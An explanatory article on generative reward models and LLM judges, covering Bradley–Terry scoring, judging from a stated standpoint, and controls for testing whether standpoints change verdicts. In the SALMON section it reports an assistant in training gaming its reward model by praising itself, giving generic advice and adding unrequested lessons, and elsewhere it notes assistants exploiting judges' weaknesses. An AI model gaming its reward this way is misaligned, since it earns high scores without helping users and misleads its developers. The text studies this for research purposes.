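# Prompting generative reward models to judge from a stated standpoint

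## Reward models that write their judgments, and the standpoints they are given

A reward model is a program that rates a language model's answers so that training can make the better-rated ones more common. Developers of chat assistants use one because most requests have no checkable answer. A test suite can show whether code runs, but no similar check exists for a condolence letter or a piece of advice. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model then scores the many answers the assistant writes during training.

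For some years, nearly all reward models were *scalar* models, which take in text and output a single number. A newer kind, the *generative reward model*, is a language model that reads the candidate answers, writes an assessment and ends with a score or a choice. Because it works from a prompt, a developer can tell it in ordinary words what to value and whose position to judge from, such as that of the user, someone the answer affects, or an impartial outsider. It is an open question whether such instructions change the model's judgments or only the prose it writes around a preference it already had.

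### From a number to a written assessment

Scalar reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. As *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) recounts, the InstructGPT and HH-RLHF projects of 2022 put a Bradley–Terry output on top of a language model, trained it on human choices between pairs, and used the resulting number as the reward. The formula is

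$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,A)\, -\, r(x,B)\right)}}$$

Here x is the user's request, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the number the reward model gives to A. The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The left side is the probability that a person shown both answers picks A. If the two numbers are equal, the probability is one half. If A's number is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The probability depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so adding ten to the number for every answer to a request doesn't change it.

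The formula has no term for the person choosing, so a single function r has to fit the pooled choices of all the annotators. *JudgeStealer* (2026) contrasts scalar reward models, whose criteria are fixed by the training data, with prompted judges, which receive their criteria when they are used. A developer could also put an instruction in a scalar model's input, but ordinary training on pairs does little to teach the model to treat it as a standard for judging.

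*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that reads a request and the candidate answers and writes a critique. A simple routine then extracts a score for each answer from the critique, by default a whole number from 1 to 10. The model can also take a list of *principles*, short texts stating what the judge should value, so a developer can give it a standpoint explicitly. Because the critique varies from one run to the next, a developer can draw several and add up the scores, whereas a scalar model would return the same number every time. The paper also describes a semi-scalar type, which writes a critique and outputs a separate number beside it.

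Before any special training, the researchers tested how principles affected the verdicts. On a hard set of chat comparisons with known better answers, the open model Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% with no principles and 64.0% with its own. It scored 68.0% with principles the researchers had selected because they led the stronger model GPT-4o to the right answer. GPT-4o's own score rose only slightly, from 76.1% without principles to 77.8% with the selected ones. Some of the gain comes from selecting principles by whether the verdict was correct. Still, the text supplied as principles can change a judge's verdicts, at least for the weaker model.

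Many generative reward models were never trained as judges. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the most common kind is "LLM-as-a-judge", a general language model prompted to evaluate. The term *LLM judge* covers any language model in that role, whether or not it was trained for it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that such judges supply rewards during training and pick the best of several answers once an assistant is in service.

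Some laboratories have now replaced scalar reward models with generative ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory's technical report on its model family, describes doing this for tasks that are hard to verify, using data guided by *rubrics*, lists of criteria for checking an answer. The network being trained also judges its own answers, so any default preference in the judging comes from the same network that wrote them.

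The evidence for switching to generative reward models is less settled than their adoption suggests. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, cites several studies in which they generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and make it harder for the assistant to earn high scores by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *RRC* (2026) finds that they rank answers much better, but that most of this advantage disappears when their output is used as a score in reinforcement learning. It attributes this to generative models learning to express comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning needs a well-graded number.

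### Scoring one answer, or choosing between two

In *pointwise* judging, the model scores one answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for this, in which the model gives its reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In *pairwise* judging, the model compares two answers and picks the better one. Feng and colleagues write the result as 1 if the first answer wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie.

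A consistent pairwise judge should prefer the same answer when the two answers swap places. Feng and colleagues checked this on 1,120 pairs. The small model Llama3-8B failed 76.2% of the time, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed 25.3% of the time. Stronger 2025 models, including GPT-5, still failed to hold a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. A verdict can therefore change even when the standpoint stays the same, and any claim about standpoints has to allow for that.

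A judge can also combine the two formats. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* reasons about both answers, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. A ranking score of 1 means the first answer is far better, and 6 means the second is far better. The six-point scale has no midpoint, so the judge has to favor one answer.

### What to value, and for whom

A prompt to a judge can specify both a *criterion* and a *standpoint*, which are easy to confuse. A criterion is what to value, such as brevity or accuracy, while a standpoint is for whom, or as whom, to value it. "Prefer the shorter answer" gives a criterion without specifying who benefits from the brevity. "Judge as the person who will receive this message" gives a standpoint, and the judge has to work out what that person cares about.

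Suppose Anna and Tom separated two months ago, and Tom asked her not to contact him for a while. Tomorrow is his birthday. Anna asks an assistant to write a message telling him that she misses him and would like to meet. Answer A is a warm, four-sentence message, ready to send. Answer B reminds her of Tom's request instead of writing the message, suggests waiting for him to get in touch, and offers to help her put her thoughts in order in the meantime.

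From Anna's standpoint, A is better. She asked for a message and got a good one, while B tells her something she already knew. She might give A an 8 out of 10 and B a 4. (All the scores here are invented.) From Tom's standpoint, B is better, and he might give it a 7 and A a 2. Even if he thinks A is well written, it helps Anna ignore the one request he made. An impartial observer has to consider both Anna's wish to speak and Tom's wish for quiet, and might find the two answers close. One observer could lean towards B because Tom had been explicit, while another could lean towards A because a birthday message is a small intrusion and Tom is free not to reply.

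No criterion settles this by itself. Helpfulness, which appears in nearly every judge prompt, favours A if the judge considers what helps Anna and B if it considers what helps Tom. Even "judge as Anna" is imprecise, because Anna may change her mind between tonight and a month later about which answer served her.

### Harsanyi's two sets of preferences

The philosophical source for this distinction is an economics paper, Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which attributes two sets of preferences to each person. *Subjective* preferences are the ones a person actually has, and they usually give extra weight to the person's own interests and those of family and friends. *Ethical* preferences are the ones the same person has when taking an impartial attitude.

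Harsanyi gave the impartial attitude a definite form. The observer chooses between social situations as if facing an equal chance of being any of the people in them. If there are n people and U_j is the utility of a situation to person j, meaning how good it is for that person, the observer's expected utility is the average:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j$$

If Anna and Tom are the only people concerned and their scores stand in for utilities, A averages (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and B averages (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5, so B wins narrowly. If Tom minded the message less and gave A a 4, A would win by 6 to 5.5. The impartial verdict therefore depends on estimating each person's score accurately, and on treating a point of Anna's as equal to a point of Tom's, an assumption economists have long disputed. The observer must also take on Tom's tastes as well as his position, so it isn't enough for Anna to imagine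 how much *she* would enjoy such a message on her own birthday.

One person can hold both sets of preferences without contradiction because she forms them from different standpoints. As a mother, she may want her son to get the last place at a school, and also think the school should draw lots for it, since that is what she would choose if she might turn out to be any of the parents. She can act on only one of these preferences, but she doesn't have to give up the other.

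Likewise, a judge model that prefers A when judging as Anna and B when judging as Tom is not being inconsistent, and one that prefers A from every standpoint may be failing to adopt the standpoints it is given. The impartial standpoint is harder to check than the other two. We can ask Anna and Tom what they think, but two sincere impartial observers may weigh other people's gains and losses differently and reach different rankings.

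### Standpoints in working prompts

Developers were writing standpoints into judge prompts by 2022. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model. The researchers gave the model a conversation, two answers and one principle, and used the probabilities it assigned to the options "(A)" and "(B)" as the label. They then trained a separate preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. This preference model supplied the reward, so the prompted judge affected the reward only indirectly.

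Most of the sixteen principles for this stage state criteria, such as choosing the less toxic or more honest answer, but a few refer to people. Under one, the model must judge which answer is less harmful and choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Under another, it must choose the answer closest to what someone like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. A third mentions the reaction of a socially aware audience.

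In the first of these prompts, the model has to predict what a wise person would say to the user, rather than how Anna or Tom would rate a response they received. The prompt describes the wise person by their virtues, so the description serves largely as a list of criteria. The researchers drew a principle at random for each comparison, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of imagining a person. They report that mixing principles made the preference model more robust than using a single one.

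The most familiar standpoint is probably the impartial judge. A widely used template, which *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) prints in full, opens with "Please act as an impartial judge". It then lists factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and tells the judge not to favour an answer for its position, length or the assistant's name. A version for the Arena-Hard benchmark, which *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reproduces, opens the same way and makes the judge write its own answer first. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives a generative reward model the role of "expert analyst and impartial judge" and restricts it to logic, accuracy and depth.

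Impartiality in these prompts means fairness between the two assistants, whereas Harsanyi's observer is impartial between the people a choice affects. Under the common template, the judge is to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, a criterion that favours A in the birthday case and takes no account of Tom. Experiments are needed to show whether instructing the judge to be impartial makes it fair even between the assistants.

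Labs currently tend to give judges criteria rather than standpoints. NVIDIA's 2026 technical report on the Nemotron 3 Ultra model describes a generative reward model that judges by written principles when a developer supplies them and by general helpfulness otherwise. Given several principles, it scores the two answers under each and then forms an overall judgment, and only the overall scores serve as the reward. NVIDIA values this arrangement because developers can target a new weakness in the assistant without retraining the judge. The model card (NVIDIA, 2026) gives an example about the weather in Los Angeles, with the principle that the answer should admit to having no real-time data. That principle is a criterion, but the slot takes free text, so a developer could as easily write "judge as the person this message is about".

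### What a standpoint might change

Suppose a judge with no standpoint in its prompt gives Anna's two answers a 7 and a 5. These scores are its *default judgment*. A developer then tells it to judge as Tom. The table shows five possible results, again with invented scores.

| Result | Score for A | Score for B | Written reasons | What Tom himself would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 | 5 | As before | B |
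| Changed wording only | 7 | 5 | Now discuss Tom's feelings | B |
| Uniform shift | 5 | 3 | Stress the intrusion | B |
| Changed verdict that misrepresents Tom | 3 | 6 | Stress the intrusion | A |
| Faithful change | 3 | 6 | Stress the intrusion | B |

An unchanged verdict is a fault only if the named party would judge differently from the default. If Tom had been hoping to hear from Anna, the 7 and the 5 would have suited him well enough.

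The result most likely to mislead a reader is a critique whose wording changes while the score stays the same. Training uses the score, but a reader may think the judge has taken Tom's side because the critique mentions him, his request and his need for distance.

A uniform shift matters almost as little. If the judge becomes equally stricter with every answer, A still leads by two points, and the predicted choice under the Bradley–Terry formula stays the same. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning method behind *DeepSeek-V4*, measures each answer against its group's average, so an equal deduction from every answer cancels out. A pairwise judge that only names a winner could not register the shift at all. The shift would matter where a developer compares scores with a fixed pass mark.

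Some changes can affect training without reversing the verdict. If A dropped to 6 and B rose to 5.5, A would still win, but by less. *RRC* describes a common practice of using the probability the judge gives to its preferred option as the reward. A fall in that probability from 90% to 60% would then change the training signal even though the winner is the same.

The judge's scores and reasons are the same in the last two rows. In one of them, though, the model has replaced Tom, who would have liked the message, with a stereotypical former partner who wants to be left alone. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from Tom or from people in his position.

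## What would show that a standpoint changed the judgment

Suppose a developer asks a judge to compare the two answers to Anna's birthday request, first with no standpoint and then as Tom, and gets a different winner the second time. Tom's standpoint may be the cause, but the change could also come from chance, the order of the answers, or simply the different wording of the prompt. If the winner stays the same, the standpoint may still have weakened the judge's preference. Writing the judgment as a sum helps separate these possibilities.

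### A shared part and a standpoint part

The sum uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge picks A divided by the probability that it picks B. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive log-odds favour A. In the Bradley–Terry formula, they equal the difference between the two rewards. For a judge working from standpoint s,

$$\ln\frac{P_s(A)}{P_s(B)} = u + v_s$$

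Here u is the log-odds when the prompt gives no standpoint. It is shared by every standpoint, and v_s is what standpoint s adds to it. The table uses invented values, with u = 1.5 throughout.

| Standpoint | v | u + v | Probability of picking A | More likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | A |
| Anna, the user | +0.3 | 1.8 | 0.86 | A |
| Tom, the third party | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 | A |
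| Tom, with a stronger effect | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | B |

In the third row, Tom's standpoint makes the judge much less sure of A, but A is still the likelier verdict. The verdict reverses only when v is below −1.5. So a judge can respond to every standpoint it is given while the same underlying preference still determines the winner.

The same v would reverse a closer pair. If u were 0.5, Tom's −0.9 would bring the total to −0.4 and B would win. The share of verdicts that a standpoint reverses therefore depends on how evenly matched the test pairs are, as well as on the judge. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested how irrelevant cues, such as a fake citation, affect typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. As with close pairs, most of the cues mainly flipped verdicts the model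 had been unsure of.

Comparing only final labels can miss large shifts in the probabilities behind them. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a typed decision model called Jev chose remedies for complaints that language models had rewritten in 36 guises. Jev's top choice was the same in every guise for 63% of the complaints in one set of rewrites and 74% in the other. Yet in about a quarter of those cases, the probability it gave to a monetary remedy varied by more than 0.10.

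A single judgment reveals only u + v. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a similar problem with human annotators, whose choices may mix a considered preference with a built-in default, such as a liking for concise answers. When the default outweighs an opposing considered preference, it reverses the annotator's choice. A Bradley–Terry model still fits the resulting choices well, so a good fit does not rule out such reversals. To estimate v, an experimenter has to change only the standpoint. Even then, u is only the judge's starting point, which may not be neutral between the parties.

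### A harsher judge can send the same signal

If a judge scores more severely "as an observer" and takes the same amount c off both rewards, the deduction cancels in the difference on which the Bradley–Terry formula depends:

$$\bigl(r(x,A) - c\bigr) - \bigl(r(x,B) - c\bigr) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

So v is zero however stern the observer's critique sounds.

The deduction also doesn't affect which assistant does best under the usual training objective, which rewards high-scoring answers but penalises drift from a reference model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves. This holds even if the deduction varies between requests. For example, the observer could be much harsher about birthday messages than about recipes, and the same assistant would still do best.

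Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any uniform shift in a judge's scores. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the result also stays the same if a judge stretches or compresses all its scores by the same factor. With only two answers in a group, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1, whether it leads by two points or by a tenth of a point.

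A change in confidence can still affect training if the judge's verdict varies from run to run. If the judge prefers A with probability 0.82, A gets +1 in 82% of runs and −1 in the rest, an average of 0.64. At 0.65, the average falls to 0.30. Tom's standpoint would then cut A's average reward by about half, even though A would still usually win. If the developer instead always used the likelier verdict, A would get +1 under both standpoints.

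Harshness does matter when a developer combines raw scores from several judges. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, simulated judges that became more critical, more generous or more reluctant to use extreme scores, while keeping the answers in the same order. The simple average of the judges' scores then explained up to 40% less of the variance in the target preferences. The drop was smaller for learned combinations of the scores.

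A limited scale can also interfere with the cancellation. If a judge scores two answers 3 and 2 out of 10 and then tries to take two points off both, both end up at the minimum of 1 and the preference becomes a tie. Finer scales help less than their number of points suggests. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 answers from 0 to 100, but the scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. The judges put between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores on multiples of five, and a small v can disappear in that rounding.

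### When the verdict should stay the same

Agreement between standpoints is often correct. If Anna asks when the notice period ends on the flat she still shares with Tom, both need the right date, so a judge that preferred a wrong date "as Tom" would be making a mistake. More generally, v should be near zero on factual questions and wherever the parties' interests coincide.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of answers that were either right or wrong. Six personas changed the accuracy of Qwen3-14B by only 0.08%, which is a good result because the correct verdict on such questions doesn't depend on the persona. When Phi-4-mini was allowed to reason at length, a "strict" persona cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% because the model began to doubt correct answers. If we counted changed verdicts as a sign of perspective-taking, we would wrongly rank Phi-4-mini above Qwen3-14B.

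A useful test needs one set of items on which the parties differ and another on which they agree. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) similarly uses some edits that invert an answer's meaning, which should flip the verdict, and others that change only its layout or phrasing, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

Pooling the two sets can make a useless judge look perfect. If Tom's choice would differ from the default on 100 of 1,000 pairs of answers, a perfect judge changes its verdict on those 100, or 10% of the total. A judge that changes 10% of its verdicts at random produces the same total, but gets only about 10 of the relevant 100 right. The experimenter also has to find out where Tom differs by asking people in his position, because using a language model's predictions would build the model's assumptions about Tom into the test.

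### Repeated runs and answer order

If a judge picks A with probability 0.82, two runs with the same prompt will disagree about 30% of the time. If the second run uses Tom's standpoint and picks A with probability 0.65, they will disagree about 40% of the time. Only the extra ten percentage points are due to the standpoint.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much verdicts vary between runs by asking GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to make each of 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that comparison. On the least consistent question, 56% did, which is possible because ties counted as a third outcome. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run result. These figures are probably higher than sampling alone would produce on a typical benchmark, because the answers were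 closely matched and their order varied between runs.

Sampling can also make a standpoint seem to matter when experimenters choose pairs based on the judge's earlier verdicts. Suppose they run the judge once, keep the pairs where it picked A but Tom prefers B, and then prompt it to judge those pairs as Tom. If the judge picks A with probability 0.82 on every pair and Tom's standpoint has no effect, about 18% of the second verdicts will still be B, and all of them will look like moves towards Tom. Rerunning the original prompt on the same pairs would also produce about 18% B verdicts, showing that sampling alone could explain the change.

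*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) includes a check of this kind for an experiment where models judged in the first person. It ran the experiment three times and measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.74 and 0.90. The eighth, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 0.44, so a standpoint effect would have to be much larger to show in its verdicts.

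Answer order adds a term to the judge's log-odds, which averaging over both orders removes. If b is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first, the judge's log-odds for A are u + v + b when A comes first and u + v − b when A comes second. The average of the two is u + v, and half the difference is b. Gondara and colleagues used this method with verdicts from −2 to +2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B favoured the second answer by 0.33, while Nemotron-3-Nano favoured the first by 0.89. When asked to compare an answer with itself, Qwen called a tie 99.6% of the time and Nemotron 42.3%.

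How much the order of the answers matters depends on the judge and the task. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, and on average 31.4% of decisions did not stay with the same answer after the two were swapped. The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested hardly changed their verdicts. The swap is still worth making under every standpoint, because a new prompt may change b as well as v.

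### How often rewording alone changes the verdict

A standpoint prompt also differs from the default prompt in its wording, and wording alone can change verdicts. The *paraphrase baseline* measures how much. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, giving each judge every item twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. In one pair of instructions, one asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other asked whether it was "accurate". The researchers measured how often each judge agreed with itself across the two wordings, then subtracted how often it agreed with itself when the wording stayed the same.

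| Task | Form of the verdict | Change in agreement due to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Rating from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Preference between two answers | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Relevance of two passages | A or B | −3.4 points |

The preference task is the closest to what a pairwise reward model does. In that task, a standpoint that changed 4% or 5% of verdicts would have had no more effect than a typical rewording. Ratings are less stable, partly because a five-point scale has more nearby values a rating can shift to. When the researchers grouped the coherence ratings into high and low, the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4.

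Subtracting a judge's agreement on rewordings from its agreement on repeats can make a noisy judge look stable. On coherence, GLM-5.2 agreed with itself on 67.0% of repeats and 61.6% of rewordings, a loss of 5.4 points. Llama3-8B agreed with itself on all repeats and 66.8% of rewordings, a loss of 33.2 points. The two were about equally unreliable across rewordings, but GLM-5.2 lost less because its agreement on repeats was already low. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore decline to interpret a result when the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats. A standpoint experiment needs the same rule, because otherwise a near-random judge will seem unaffected by the standpoint.

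Other studies are less reassuring about the effect of wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models established judge prompts, each in five wordings. With a fixed prompt, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. Across the wordings, it averaged 0.69 when the judge had to decide whether an answer followed from the evidence, but only 0.28 for general quality on a ten-point scale. Human annotators given the same rewordings reached 0.80, so differences in meaning do not fully explain the models' disagreement. Yagubyan found that a second template with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, though on only ten questions.

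The wording of the material can matter as well as the instruction's. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* found that persona effects that held up across both sets of rewrites explained about 1.6% of the variation in Jev's probability for a given complaint, while systematic differences between the two models that did the rewriting explained 47%. The personas belonged to the people complaining rather than to the judge, but an experimenter testing standpoints should likewise write each one in several ways and check that judgments differ more between standpoints than between phrasings of the same standpoint.

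### Irrelevant personas as a placebo

Telling the model to "judge as Tom" may change its behaviour simply because it is playing someone, and rewording doesn't control for that. A placebo persona tests for this by giving the judge an identity irrelevant to the question, such as a name or a favourite colour. If "your favorite color is green" changes the verdict as often as "you are the person who will receive this message", then Tom's interests probably have little to do with the result.

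Placebo personas, which add only irrelevant details, can have large effects. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with personas based on twelve names and six favourite colours, across 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. These details significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona, with drops of almost 30 percentage points. These figures are for the worst persona in each set, so the average name lowers performance less. The models were also answering questions rather than judging answers.

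To test judges for bias, Lukassen and colleagues added a neutral note saying that a software engineer wrote one of the answers, which showed the effect of any note about identity. They also subtracted the rate at which verdicts change when the same prompt is sent twice. If a judge repeats its verdict 97% of the time and keeps it 90% of the time after a change to the prompt, the *excess* is 7 points. They call the excess a bias only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 points, a sensible threshold for a standpoint effect too.

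A standpoint can also change judgments it should not affect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to act as users who liked or disliked risk, and the models' choice of phone-case colour changed too. When the prompt stated the user's colour preferences, the colour choices shifted by more than 0.15 in probability in at most 3.6% of test cases. When it said that the user had no colour preference, 37.7% to 76.3% of cases still shifted by that much. Tom's move from 0.82 to 0.65 would just have exceeded this threshold.

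The models in that experiment could correctly report that the user had no colour preference, yet their choices shifted with the user's attitude to risk. Similarly, a judge prompted with Tom's standpoint could start to favour short answers. Testing it on answers that differ only in length, where length doesn't matter to Tom, would reveal this.

### Comparing whole distributions of ratings

The controls so far can show that a standpoint changed something. To find out whether it moved the judge closer to the people it describes, an experimenter needs ratings from those people, who rarely all agree. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, therefore compare the judge's probability for each point on a five-point scale with the share of the group that chose it.

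Their measure is the *earth mover's distance*. If each distribution is a row of five piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where moving the whole amount by one step counts as 1. With p and q as the two distributions,

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j\le k}p_j - \sum_{j\le k}q_j\right|$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares of ratings below each of the four boundaries between points. The similarity score is s = 1 − EMD/4, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 when everyone in one group chose 1 and everyone in the other chose 5.

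One of their examples is a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated from 1, not offensive at all, to 5, very offensive. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5.

| Share of the group rating it | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 or lower | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 or lower | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 or lower | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The gaps add up to 1.0, so the similarity is 0.75. Yet both groups have a mean rating of exactly 2.5, so comparing means would show no difference between four people who were mildly bothered and four who split between indifference and outrage.

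Occhipinti and colleagues score a standpoint by taking the judge's similarity to the group with a profile and subtracting its similarity without one. A positive difference, which they call Δs, means that the profile moved the judge closer to the group. For this comment, the language model Llama 70B's similarity to the men was 0.76 with no profile and 0.91 when it was told to judge as a man, so Δs is about +0.15.

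The woman's profile changed Llama's ratings much more but hardly improved them. Llama's mean rating fell from 3.47 to 1.20, past the women's mean of 2.5, because it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Its similarity to the women rose only from 0.64 to 0.675, a Δs of about +0.04. Its mean ended up further from theirs, going from 0.97 too high to 1.30 too low.

Four raters are too few to rely on. If one of the women had given a 2 instead of a 1, Δs would have been −0.09. The researchers average over about 268,000 combinations of text and profile for each model. They also check how often the judge's most likely rating matches the group's most common one, because a judge that spreads its probability across many ratings tends to score well against any group whose members disagree.

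### What each measure can establish

If stating a standpoint changes more verdicts than repeats, rewordings and placebos do, that is good evidence that the standpoint influences the judge's choices, but it doesn't show whose interests those choices now reflect. If it changes no more verdicts than they do, that shows only that its effect, v, was too small to overturn the verdicts on the tested pairs; it might have overturned verdicts on closer ones. Comparing the judge's probabilities can detect this smaller effect, but whether it matters for training depends on how the developer turns the judge's output into a reward.

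A stricter test is reversal, which gives the judge the same pair under two opposed criteria and checks that the winner changes. If it does, an instruction can outweigh u. A judge that passes may still not respond to a standpoint, because a standpoint doesn't specify which way the judgment should move.

Δs compares the judge's ratings with those of real people, but it also rewards uniform shifts, which don't affect training. Suppose people in Tom's position all rate both messages one step lower than the judge does by default. If the judge lowers both of its ratings by one step, its similarity to theirs rises from 0.75 to 1 for each message, but the gap between the two messages stays the same, and so does the preference signal. For a reward model, it is more informative to compare the judge's choices with those people's choices on pairs where they would disagree with its default.

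## Reward models trained to follow written principles

A general language model can ignore a principle in its prompt, because its training may have done little to connect such principles to verdicts. To strengthen that connection, researchers since 2023 have trained reward models on examples in which the right verdict depends on a written principle. If the training works, v, the part of the log-odds that an instruction adds, should grow relative to u, the shared part, at least for instructions like those in the training data.

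### SALMON and its negated principles

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an "instructable reward model". It outputs a scalar score without a critique, but it takes a list of judging principles as input along with the request and the answer. In Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI, the preference model that supplied the reward did not receive the principles behind its training labels.

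To make their training data, the researchers took two answers, A and B, from their starting model and asked the same model which one better satisfied a given principle. The preference score was the log-odds of choosing A, averaged over both orders of the answers. They also wrote a negative version of each principle. For each training example, they drew a few principles at random, negated some of them, and set the label using the principle with the largest difference in score.

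Suppose answer A scores 2.0 higher than answer B on brevity, and B scores 0.5 higher on ethics (invented scores). With both principles in their positive form, the label is A. With brevity in its negative form, the label becomes B for the same request and answers, so a model that ignores the principles can't get both examples right. But the negative forms weren't always exact opposites. Under the positive form of the Concise principle, an answer should address the task efficiently, while under the negative form it should avoid addressing the task, rather than be long.

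Before it was trained on any of these examples, the model learned default preferences from 160,000 human comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and another 160,000 comparisons from a Stanford dataset.

During reinforcement learning, the assistant learned to score well without answering better. It praised itself at the end of an answer, gave general advice instead of a solution, or added lessons nobody had asked for. The researchers wrote a principle against each habit and added it to the reward model's input, without retraining the model. They report that this worked markedly well. The finished assistant, Dromedary-2, scored 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades. It had scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning, and Meta's Llama-2-Chat of the same size scored 6.88. But these scores measure the assistant's answers, so they don't show how far the reward model would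 follow a principle that opposed its default.

### Principles that the judge writes for itself

After testing principles with Gemma and GPT-4o, Liu and colleagues trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, that writes its own principles for each request. In the earlier test, self-written principles improved Gemma's score on the hard chat set but slightly lowered GPT-4o's. On a second set, about following precise instructions, self-written principles lowered both models' scores by a fraction of a point. Principles selected because they had led GPT-4o to the right answer raised both models' scores on both sets.

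The researchers therefore trained the judge to write better principles. In the first stage, the judge wrote principles, critiques and scores for requests whose best answer the researchers already knew. They kept the attempts that gave that answer the highest score and dropped requests that the judge always got right. In the second stage, reinforcement learning gave the judge +1 when the known best answer scored highest and −1 otherwise. In use, the judge runs several times with new principles and shuffled answers, and each answer's scores are added together. A second model can screen out poor runs before the scores are added.

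The target was the same preferred answer no matter what principles the judge wrote. The training therefore rewards the judge for finding the considerations behind the annotators' choice. It gives the judge no practice in applying someone else's considerations when they lead to a different answer.

DeepSeek-GRM also sees the answers before it writes its principles. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that a judge that does this tends to write criteria that suit the answers it has just read, and that an assistant in training learns to exploit this. The remedy is for the judge to write its criteria from the question alone. The same precaution seems wise for standpoints. If a judge reads Anna's warm message before working out what Tom cares about, it may describe him as someone who would enjoy it.

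Including some bad rubrics in a test makes it easier to see whether a judge uses rubrics at all. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small judges and tested them on 300 difficult pairs. For each pair, the untrained version of the model had written five rubrics, and GPT-5 had rated at least one good and at least one bad.

| Rubric in the prompt | Judge built on Tulu3-8B | Judge built on Qwen3-8B |
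|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The bad rubrics lowered the judges' accuracy by more than ten points, and took the Tulu judge well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the judges were not ignoring the rubrics. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one, so "good" partly means "points to the right answer". That makes the experiment less useful as a test of rubric quality, but more useful as a test of whether a rubric's text changes the verdict.

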